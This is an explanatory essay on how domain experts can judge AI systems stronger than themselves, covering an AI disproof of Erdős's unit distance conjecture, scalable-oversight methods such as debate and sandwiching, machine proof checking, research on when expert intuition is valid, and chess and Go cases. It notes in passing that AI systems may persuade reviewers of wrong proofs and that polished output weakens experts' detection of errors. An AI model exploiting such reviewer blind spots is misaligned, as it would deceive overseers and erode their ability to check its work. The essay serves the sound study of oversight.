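# Using domain experts to evaluate AI systems stronger than they are

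## When the system under review is stronger than its reviewer

Expert evaluation of AI means asking domain experts to judge the quality of an AI system's output in their field. For example, physicians grade medical answers, programmers read generated code, and mathematicians referee proofs. A *domain expert* is someone highly skilled in a field, as judged by their peers or track record. The practice developed when experts were clearly better at the work than the machines, which is no longer true in some fields. A *superhuman system* does a given task better than the best human experts, though it may still be weak at other tasks or in rare cases. People still ask experts to judge such systems because there is no general substitute.

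A clear case came from mathematics in May 2026. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in an evenly spaced row give about n pairs. Erdős got slightly more with a suitably scaled square grid: n raised to a power a little above 1, where the excess over 1 shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and for eighty years nobody found one that did. Then an internal OpenAI model produced arrangements whose excess doesn't shrink. In the version that mathematicians later tidied up, the power is roughly 1 + 6 × 10^-38, which disproves the conjecture because any fixed excess is enough, however small.

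Two OpenAI staff members asked Daniel Litt whether the proof was correct. He had little experience with the problem but knew the algebraic number theory in the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was right. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly worked on the problem and had tried and failed to build a counterexample. He had even thought of the proof's key idea but found it too unruly to pursue. But he wrote that he would accept the paper for any journal without hesitation. Both accounts appear in Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, where nine mathematicians rework the proof and comment on it. OpenAI's announcement, *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, cites the outside check as confirmation. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI had also solicited the nine mathematicians'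 paper, so the developer helped choose its own referees.

### Four kinds of judgement

Tsimerman could judge something he had not managed to make. But an evaluator may ask an expert to produce an answer, check someone else's answer, choose the better of two answers, or predict how a strategy will turn out before anyone has completed it. An expert who does one of these tasks well may not do the others well.

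An expert may be able to check a proof without being able to produce it, because producing it involves much more search. Tsimerman lists some of the choices involved in building the construction: how big to make the primes, how big to make the ball that holds the points, whether to take large products, and how much "splitting" to demand of the primes when every extra demand makes a suitable number system harder to find. In a finished proof those choices have been made, and the reader only has to confirm that each step follows. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine in Alon and colleagues, believes that the same people would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had assembled them a month earlier and they had put in similar hours. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, so if she is right, the counterexample had gone unfound more for lack of attention than for lack of talent.

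Conversely, a person who can make one kind of argument isn't necessarily able to check another kind. Timothy Gowers, who has produced a great deal of celebrated mathematics, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail.

It is also easier to rule an answer out than to confirm it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say that it isn't a cardiovascular one. A reviewer can reject an answer after finding one flaw, but confirming it takes knowledge of every subject it involves. When a question spans several specialities, perhaps no single person has that knowledge.

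Comparing two answers is easier than judging how good either is in absolute terms. In much of AI training, people pick the better of two outputs, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they pick. But people can pick a winner even when both answers are wrong, and they can compare with very little information. Gowers at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He had ranked the difficulty of the two feats before he knew anything about the solution. His ranking may have been sound, but he could not tell from it whether the argument was valid.

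The experts did worst at prediction. Most of them believed the conjecture, and Will Sawin, also writing in Alon and colleagues, explains why even the right strategy looked hopeless. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the whole-number grid with one built from a richer number system, and then let the set of points grow. Whichever system one picks, the calculation gives Erdős's old bound again, so there is no hint that the choice of system matters. The model's construction instead kept the size parameter fixed and let the number systems grow more complicated. An expert forecasting in April whether a sequence of number systems would help had a respectable mathematical reason to say no, but could still have read the proof in May and found it correct. When OpenAI released a much larger batch of results that October, Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions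 to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of them "complete science fiction".

This matters for anyone who evaluates plans, since a plan offers no finished product to walk through line by line.

### Scoring the judge

*Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome, whether or not anyone knows it. An *answer key* is the record evaluators treat as the ground truth, and it can be wrong. For example, if an examiner in April 2026 had asked an AI system whether Erdős's conjecture was true, and had based the key on prevailing expert opinion, the examiner would have marked the right answer wrong.

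Two numbers describe how well an expert checks a system's outputs. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the expert rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs that the expert rejects. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and an expert rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The detection rate is 60% and the false rejection rate is 10%. Neither number means much alone, because rejecting everything gives a perfect detection rate and accepting everything gives a false rejection rate of zero. Accuracy can also mislead. This expert judges 870 of the 1,000 answers correctly, while someone who accepts every answer judges 900 correctly without catching a single error.

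If the system improves until only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and the expert's two rates stay the same, the expert will reject 6 wrong answers and 99 correct ones. A rejection is then far more likely to be the expert's mistake than the system's.

Both rates are defined against the ground truth, but in practice an evaluator has only an answer key. If experts wrote the key and the system knows more than they do, some of the system's apparent errors will be mistakes in the key.

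### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

AI systems stronger than their reviewers are already routine in mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes frontier AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, and reports that AI systems, or people leaning heavily on them, solved dozens in the few months before December 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous of all, was solved on 20 November. But the ability is uneven, so a reviewer can't tell from a system's reputation whether a particular answer is above or below their own level. OpenAI's October batch covered 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company had given its model. By the time Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) published *On mass-produced math* a few days later, three of the proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs, which they call normal at the frontier of the subject.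 In physics, the best agent in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test on 50 unpublished research-level problems, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost under $3 a problem, yet the physicists who ran the test also discussed why agents had led no breakthroughs in their field.

### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers anticipated this situation and use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them, usually with help from AI. The idea was narrower at first. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote of "scalable supervision" for cases where a person can judge whether an objective has been met, but evaluating it often would take too much time or money. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) credited the 2016 paper but defined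 the problem as overseeing AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of what a task demands. The main difficulty was now the reviewer's ability rather than the reviewer's time. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output exceeds expert understanding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and the paper quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case in which a frontier lab has used a scalable oversight protocol in production.

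All of these methods ultimately depend on human judgment. In *debate*, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less able judge, a human in the original proposal, chooses between them. In *sandwiching*, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts or an answer key check the result. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision that anyone can give the model. That premise was reasonable for tasks on which specialists still beat the model, but it fails for a superhuman system, where the experts' judgment is also fallible.

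Having other AI systems do the supervising postpones the difficulty, because someone still needs grounds for trusting the first overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models the probability that oversight succeeds as a function of the capabilities of the overseer and the system it oversees. It then studies a sequence in which a trusted model oversees a stronger untrusted one, which becomes the trusted overseer at the next step.

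Mathematics has gone furthest in removing people from the process. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a program that mechanically verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, which no referee could read. A day later, the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independently written checkers had accepted the proof, and two further programs had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis exactly as Mathlib states it. People still had to judge whether Mathlib's statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.

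So the experts only had to read a short statement, which they could do without understanding the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own machine checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He has also drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with AI help (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The draft still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

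### Four assumptions behind expert oversight

Medical advice, research plans and most other professional work have no equivalent of Lean. Expert oversight of such work depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail separately.

**Checking is easier than producing.** The unit distance proof fits this well, but it was a favorable case. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians in Alon and colleagues, attributes the smooth verification to the proof's short length. He says the complete argument takes a few pages for a reader with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Wood is more worried. She points out that a famous success leaves out all the times an AI wrongly claimed a proof, and she expects that in many cases AI will convince people it has a proof more easily than it will find a correct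 one.

Agreement between experts signals truth when they err independently of one another. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that several judges tend to miss together, so their agreement doesn't show they are right. Mathematicians had one about Erdős's unit distance conjecture for decades. Gowers describes being too convinced that a proof would arrive in time, because the conjecture implies a related one about distinct distances, which other mathematicians had since proved. The nine mathematicians' later agreement that the disproof is correct deserves more weight, because they rebuilt the argument, simplified it and somewhat generalised it.

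**Experts can fail to notice when they are out of their depth in their own field.** Gowers and Litt both said where their competence stopped, which lets whoever runs an evaluation send the question to someone else. This was easy for them to recognize because they hadn't studied that whole branch of mathematics. Experts are less likely to notice an error inside their own speciality, in an argument that looks familiar, and some fields give them too little feedback to learn where their limits lie. Gowers also wrote that, if asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. By then he had seen the reactions of people who understood the proof in detail, so a panel that counted his verdict as a separate vote would partly be counting theirs twice.

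An expert with AI help must judge better than the AI alone, or the human adds expense and perhaps harm. Bowman and colleagues found early support for this with non-experts. People who questioned an unreliable chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone on two sets of hard questions. But that assistant was often wrong, so people had many mistakes to catch. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred answers, the expert in the worked example above, if allowed to overrule it, would reject 99 correct answers for every 6 wrong ones. AI help would have to cut those false rejections drastically for the pair to do better than the system alone.

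## Deciding whether experts can judge the task at all

In some tasks, long experience doesn't teach people to tell good work from bad, so an evaluator can hire eminent specialists and still get verdicts no better than a student's. Psychologists have studied which tasks these are since the 1950s. Nearly all of their evidence predates modern AI, but an evaluator can use it to check whether a task is one experts can judge before paying for a panel.

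The best-known account of when experts can judge a task is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, including the intuition of professionals, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying cases where it succeeds. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but when they compared their evidence, they agreed on most of the important points.

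### Firefighters, nurses and clinicians

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of fire companies decide what to do. Most of the time the commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders had learned patterns from more than a decade of fires, real and imagined, and these brought a plausible plan to mind when they saw the scene. They imagined carrying out the plan and gave the order if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it, and they considered another plan only when they couldn't easily fix the first.

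Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit had a similar skill. They could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific incidents with them. Some of these cues were not yet in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings.

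The sceptical tradition goes back to Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas predicted better in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the judges had. A much later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 such comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

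In 1955, Kahneman was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After a field test and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict their performance. Statistics from the training school showed that these predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman accepted the statistics, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

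### What skilled judgement needs

Kahneman and Klein reconcile the two bodies of evidence with Herbert Simon's idea that intuition is simply recognition. In his account, a cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. If that is right, skilled intuition has two preconditions. The setting must be a *high-validity environment*, meaning that its cues are reliably linked to outcomes. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

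The expert needn't be able to name the cues, as the nurses show. A task can also have high validity when its outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where a skilled player reliably finds better bets even though many of them lose. Picking individual shares does not have high validity, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They predict rain every day from pressure, wind and similar cues, and learn within 24 hours whether they were right. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%. Clinical psychologists, by contrast, may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed.

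Weather forecasters' confidence is informative because they have so often seen whether their forecasts were right. In most other fields, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Across the judgements that researchers have studied, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and weak, repetitive evidence can be consistent. Intuitions also feel the same whether or not they come from real skill. So to find out whether experts can do the task, an evaluator has to look at the setting and at what the experts have had a chance to learn from it, rather than ask them how sure they are.

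### Goldberg's clinicians and their models

Even when some cues are valid, people use them unevenly. The classic demonstration is Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), which reanalysed judgements that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each psychologist rated 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and the hospitals' diagnoses served as the answer key.

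For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the 11 weights that best reproduced their ratings from the patients' scores. He didn't use the true diagnoses to build these models, so each was only a simplified copy of the psychologist. He then used each model to rate the patients and compared both sets of ratings with the true diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses and the typical model's had 0.31, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied for 86% of the psychologists. When Goldberg built each model from only a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate 79% of the time.

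How can a copy beat the original when it knows nothing extra? Goldberg answers with an equation from earlier work on judgement:

accuracy of the judge = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

accuracy of the model = G × R_e

R_e is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnoses (0.46 here), and G is how closely the judge's implicit formula resembles that best one (0.68 on average). Their product is the model's 0.31. R_s is how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula. It averaged 0.77, which cuts 0.31 to about 0.24. C measures whether the judge's departures from that formula help predict the diagnoses. It was slightly positive, at 0.08, and adds back about 0.05. The psychologists therefore lost more accuracy by departing from their formulas for no good reason than they gained from justified exceptions. Goldberg blames boredom, fatigue, illness and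 distraction. He inferred this noise from the regressions and did not report showing anyone the same profile twice, but Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency the only plausible explanation.

Removing the noise improved accuracy only slightly, though. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings also removed much of the noise and raised accuracy to 0.35, and modelling could not raise it further. A formula derived from known diagnoses, which just added three of the scales and subtracted two, reached 0.44. Averaging cancels the errors that judges make separately but keeps the ones they share, so some of the remaining gap probably arose because the psychologists made the same mistakes about which scales matter.

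The best psychologist scored 0.39, better than the whole group averaged. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that person without the diagnoses. How closely psychologists followed their own formulas was unrelated to their accuracy, and resembling the group average was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. An evaluator with no answer key has the same problem when choosing which panel members to trust.

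### Skill at some tasks and not at others

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two traditions had reached different conclusions because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had looked at fields like physics, where the object of study holds still. He sorted professions by the evidence on their performance:

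| Experts did well | Experts did poorly | On both lists |
|---|---|---|
| livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | nurses, physicians, auditors |

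The last column is probably the most useful to an evaluator. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern *fractionated expertise*, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and not at others, and they believe it is the rule. Auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can estimate what a company is worth but can't predict how its share price will change, although the two questions sound almost the same. Because a single job title covers both kinds of task, evaluators should screen the specific task rather than rely on the title.

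Fractionated expertise also leads to overconfidence, because experts who succeed at one task wrongly assume they will succeed at the next. Engineers and weather forecasters tend to avoid this by refusing questions outside their competence, as Gowers and Litt did with the unit distance proof. Kahneman and Klein connect the habit in those professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

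Some tasks are beyond everyone. Philip Tetlock collected long-term political and economic forecasts from highly educated, experienced experts, and after fifteen years it was clear that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler describe the experts as marginally better than novices. Kahneman and Klein attribute the poor forecasts more to the task than to the people. Their example is that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

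Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and timely, and "wicked" when it is missing or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can grow confident in judgements that are quite wrong. Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, so he spread the disease himself, and the resulting illnesses appeared to prove him right.

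Experts who review AI output often never find out whether an answer they rejected was right, because nobody follows it up. A hiring manager has a similar problem. She sees how the people she hired turned out but not the ones she rejected, so she can't learn whether her reasons for rejecting them were any good.

### When a machine did the work

Experts learned to judge quality from human work, where polish and command of detail are valid signs of competence. A person who writes a medical opinion that uses every term correctly, cites the right trials and anticipates the obvious objection has usually studied for years, and that study also makes the opinion more likely to be sound. A language model can produce the same polish and detail without the competence, so they are weaker evidence of quality in its work. Experts still rely on them out of habit.

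Hogarth gives an everyday example of such a cue. Shoppers can guess their supermarket bill from how full the cart looks, because they buy much the same mixture of things every week. If somebody else fills the cart, it can look just as full but cost three times as much, and a shopper judging by fullness won't notice the difference.

The same habit can also mislead experts about people. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, but Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that they still gave too much weight to a player's appearance. If confidence comes from how coherent a story is, a system that writes coherently on any subject will tend to make its reviewers confident whether or not it is right.

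Experts can also reject a correct machine answer because it looks wrong to them. In one experiment, chess masters who glanced at a position from a real game could recall it far better than novices, but they lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Their memory depended on patterns from games that people play. A correct machine answer isn't random, so the comparison is limited, but the answer may lack the features by which an expert usually recognises good work. The unit distance construction used an approach that specialists had a respectable reason to think hopeless. Correct but unfamiliar answers like this should raise the false rejection rate, and polished wrong answers should lower the detection rate.

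An AI system can make an expert's judgement worse by changing how the evidence is presented, even if the information it gives is accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of its features, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they then saw the photograph. The list seems to have interfered with their own routine for looking. A physician who grades an AI diagnosis using the system's summary of the case may judge less well for the same reason.

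None of these studies used the output of modern AI, so the argument is a prediction based on how people learn. Experts could still learn new cues from machine work if they judged enough of it and found out each time whether they were right, though a new version of the system might make some of those cues obsolete.

Kahneman and Klein give a reason for more optimism. Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but those grandmasters could recognise that an idea was sound when someone led them through it. Kahneman and Klein compare this to a creativity test in which few people can quickly find the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone who hears "sky" accepts it. If this holds generally, experts can judge a stronger system as long as it explains its answers.

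The claim that weaker players can recognize a good idea once it is explained holds best in fields like chess, where a player can test the explanation by trying the replies. Players who do this rarely reject sound ideas, but we don't know how often they would accept an unsound idea explained just as fluently. An evaluator needs to know both rates, and can measure the second by including explanations of answers already known to be wrong.

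### Screening questions

An evaluator can put the following questions to any task before recruiting anyone.

1. Can a person see something in the output, or check something about it, that is reliably linked to whether it is right?
2. Have these experts judged many cases of this kind and soon learned whether they were right?
3. Could their own decisions have distorted or hidden that feedback?
4. Is this the task they practised, or only one that sounds like it?
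5. Do their cues still work when a machine produced the output? If not, can they do without those cues and check the substance step by step?

If the answer to the first question is no, a better panel won't help. A bad answer to one of the others may be fixable by choosing different experts or giving them practice with feedback.

Mathematical proofs do well on these questions. Each step either follows or doesn't, the proof doesn't change while it is being checked, and mathematics is on Shanteau's list of fields where experts judge well. Feedback is imperfect, though, since a referee who passes a wrong proof may never hear about it. The fourth question matters a great deal, as Gowers's case shows. On the fifth, the repairs to OpenAI's October batch showed that a polished appearance is little guarantee that a proof is correct. But a reader with the right background can ignore the polish and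 check the steps. The evaluator should therefore pay for line-by-line checking and put little weight on a quick impression, even a famous person's.

Whether physicians can judge an AI system's diagnosis depends on the condition. Kahneman and Klein rate medicine as fairly high in validity, but Shanteau lists physicians both among the experts who perform well and among those who perform poorly. For a common infection that a laboratory test confirms within days, an experienced physician has had plenty of chances to learn. A rare disease may be new to the same physician, and in psychiatry the reference diagnosis may itself be another clinician's opinion. Emergency physicians see how a patient does that night but often miss what happens months later, so they are better placed to judge whether the system's advice is safe for now than whether it is best in the long run. Whatever the condition, physicians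 evaluating the system should see the patient's original images and results, not only the system's account of them.

A panel of experts can't reliably judge whether a ten-year policy strategy will work. Nobody has had enough practice, because the feedback takes a decade to arrive, comes only once, and is mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in those years. If a government adopts the strategy, nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that intuitions shouldn't be taken at face value, but they differ a little on how much weight to give them in major business decisions such as acquisitions. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that none of these decisions are high-validity, but that they have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was more wary, especially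 when a problem is nearly unique.

A machine might still forecast such things somewhat better than people do. Formulas have long predicted better than experts where cues are weak, because they pick up faint patterns and apply them consistently. An expert who can't see those patterns can't reliably tell whether a machine has found some or has only written a persuasive strategy.

Parts of the strategy do pass the screen. A lawyer can check whether it describes current law correctly, and a budget analyst can check whether the sums add up and whether the first year's spending is feasible. The panel can also look for ways the plan might fail. In Klein's "premortem", people imagine that the plan has already ended in disaster and have two minutes to write down why. These checks can expose a bad strategy. If the panel instead rates the whole plan eight out of ten, the evaluator learns how convincing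 the experts found it, but very little about how the next ten years would go.

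## How well strong chess and Go players judge stronger machines

Every position in chess and Go has a correct result, the one reached if both sides play as well as possible. Computers have worked out that result exactly for chess endings with few pieces, and programs much stronger than any person give a good estimate for other positions in both games. Researchers can therefore ask a grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) about a machine's move and later check whether the grandmaster was right, which they cannot do with an expert's judgment of a ten-year policy strategy.

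Chess and Go also offer unusually good conditions for learning, because the rules never change, players practise for decades, and every game ends in a result. If strong players can't judge stronger machines under these conditions, there is little reason to expect experts in messier fields to do better. Success in chess and Go would be weaker evidence about those fields, since it might depend on these advantages.

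### Endings with a known answer

An *endgame tablebase* is a database of the result and best move for every possible position with a given small set of pieces. To build one, a computer first lists all the positions (about 40,000 for king and queen against king) and marks those that are already checkmate. It then works backwards. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every available move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. When a move captures a piece, the computer looks up the result in a smaller table it built earlier.

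Chess endgame tables are calculated without relying on anyone's opinion about good chess. Complete tables now exist for all endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, which is about 424 trillion positions. Work on eight-piece endings is still under way in 2026.

Some of these tables overturned what experts had long believed. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a knight seemed able to hold out against two bishops. Their book gave no analysis of it, yet for more than 130 years every authority agreed that the bishops couldn't win once the defender had set up such a position. In 1983 Ken Thompson built the table for this ending, which showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, though they may need 66 moves to capture the knight. The later authorities had probably taken the verdict from the earlier ones, so their agreement was weaker evidence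 than it looked.

Under tournament rules, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but some tablebases ignore this rule. In one of the longest of these endings, a defender could therefore draw a real game that such a tablebase counts as lost. So even with a perfect table, an evaluator would have to decide whether the experts were asked about the game in theory or as people play it.

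Experts also got some difficult endings right. Howard Staunton concluded in 1847 that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, and that one bishop and two knights normally don't. Tablebases later confirmed both. People retell the overturned verdicts because they were surprising, so we can't use those stories to estimate how often the old experts were wrong.

In queen against rook, by contrast, the experts had the result right. Players had known since the eighteenth century that the queen wins. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* says that Thompson and his friends challenged top players at a tournament in New Jersey to win with the queen against a computer that used a tablebase to defend perfectly. The players said it was "quite easy" but repeatedly failed. One of them, the US champion Walter Browne, started his best-known attempt from a position winnable in 31 moves, and after 45 he realised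 that he wouldn't win within the fifty allowed. He studied the ending, tried again later that month from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Browne and the others knew who should win but badly misjudged how hard the win was. They had presumably learned the ending against human defenders, who make mistakes. Browne improved quickly once he had a perfect opponent to practise against.

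One obstacle in the ending of queen against rook is a defence in which the rook stays on the third row from the edge. To break it, the attacker has to pull the queen back from a square where it seems to dominate the board. The grandmaster John Nunn, who wrote three books based on tablebases, thinks a player has to know this method beforehand, while a strong player could probably work out how to beat another common defence during the game. The tablebases had been available for decades when the grandmaster Alexander Morozevich failed to win with the queen in a 2006 game.

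Chess players call a move "quiet" when it makes no capture or immediate threat, and the endgame tables contain some quiet moves that nobody can explain. The blog post *can we solve chess one day* (2010) describes a position that could have arisen from a game between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force checkmate in 99 moves, but only by first moving the king one square sideways. The more natural moves, checking with the rook or pushing the pawn that White needs to promote, don't win. The post's two writers admit that they don't understand the king move and know it is right only because the table contains it.

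### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The score of 3½ to 2½ doesn't show that the machine was much stronger than he was, so the match is mainly evidence about how an expert judges an opponent of about his own level.

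In the second game against Kasparov, Deep Blue could have invaded with its queen and gained a big advantage. Instead it exchanged pawns and made a quiet bishop move. The Independent's annotator gave the bishop move a cautious exclamation mark, in brackets, and thought this way of playing demoralised Kasparov, who resigned eight moves later.

Kasparov probably shouldn't have resigned. The Independent reported during the match that he had resigned a drawn position, probably for the first time in his life. He could have advanced his queen, let Deep Blue take a bishop, and then made a quiet rook move, after which his queen could either win a bishop back or keep checking White's king forever. One computer found a pawn move that seemed to spoil this plan, but further analysis found an answer. The question isn't entirely settled, and the position has far too many pieces for a tablebase to decide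 it. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn", and a contributor to the forum thread *Deep Blue* argues that White would still have had practical chances.

The best player in the world resigned without finding the defence, perhaps because he assumed that a machine calculating some 200 million moves a second would not have left him a draw. Any reviewer could make this kind of mistake. Someone who believes that the system has already checked everything has less reason to look for the flaw.

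Kasparov made another kind of mistake in the last game against Deep Blue. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, he chose a pawn move in the opening that he knew would invite a very strong sacrifice, but he expected Deep Blue to play something else. Deep Blue made the sacrifice and won. Kasparov had judged the sacrifice correctly but wrongly predicted what the machine would do. A reviewer who understands a subject perfectly can make the same error about an AI system.

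### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game is the most famous single move by a machine, and people often cite it as proof that experts can recognise superhuman play. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the move completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people were still discussing it years later as an example of knowledge that a machine had and humans lacked.

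The experts' surprise at AlphaGo's move shows only that they hadn't predicted it, and a blunder might have surprised them just as much. The move's reputation grew after everyone knew that AlphaGo had won the game and the match, and it is easy to admire a strange move once it has worked. To learn whether professionals could tell that this one was good, someone would have to collect their verdicts on it before the result was known, and also on equally strange moves that were bad.

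### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut and colleagues ran a more careful test of whether AlphaZero had ideas that top players lacked but could learn. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They treated an idea as a direction in the program's internal activity and searched for directions linked to particular plans. They kept those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI system could learn from examples. They then chose positions that illustrated each remaining idea well and used them as puzzles.

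Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, a level that fewer than fifty players had reached a decade earlier. Each of them first solved a set of puzzles with no help. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the main lines it had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

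| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, which would happen about one time in sixteen if each had an even chance of getting better or worse. This is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The experiment also had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so practice or easier puzzles in the second set could explain some of the gain. The experiment makes it plausible that a few of the best players in the world can pick up some of a stronger program's ideas from examples. It doesn't establish how large the gain is, or whether an ordinary master would learn anything.

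The grandmasters' comments are at least as interesting as their scores. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it further forward, where a pawn could chase it back to that same square. Although this appears to waste time, the pawn's advance weakens the area around Black's king, which in one line lets White give up the queen and stand better. The grandmaster hadn't found the idea, but after seeing the calculations called it clever and explained why it worked, which is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's point about Bobby Fischer's rivals.

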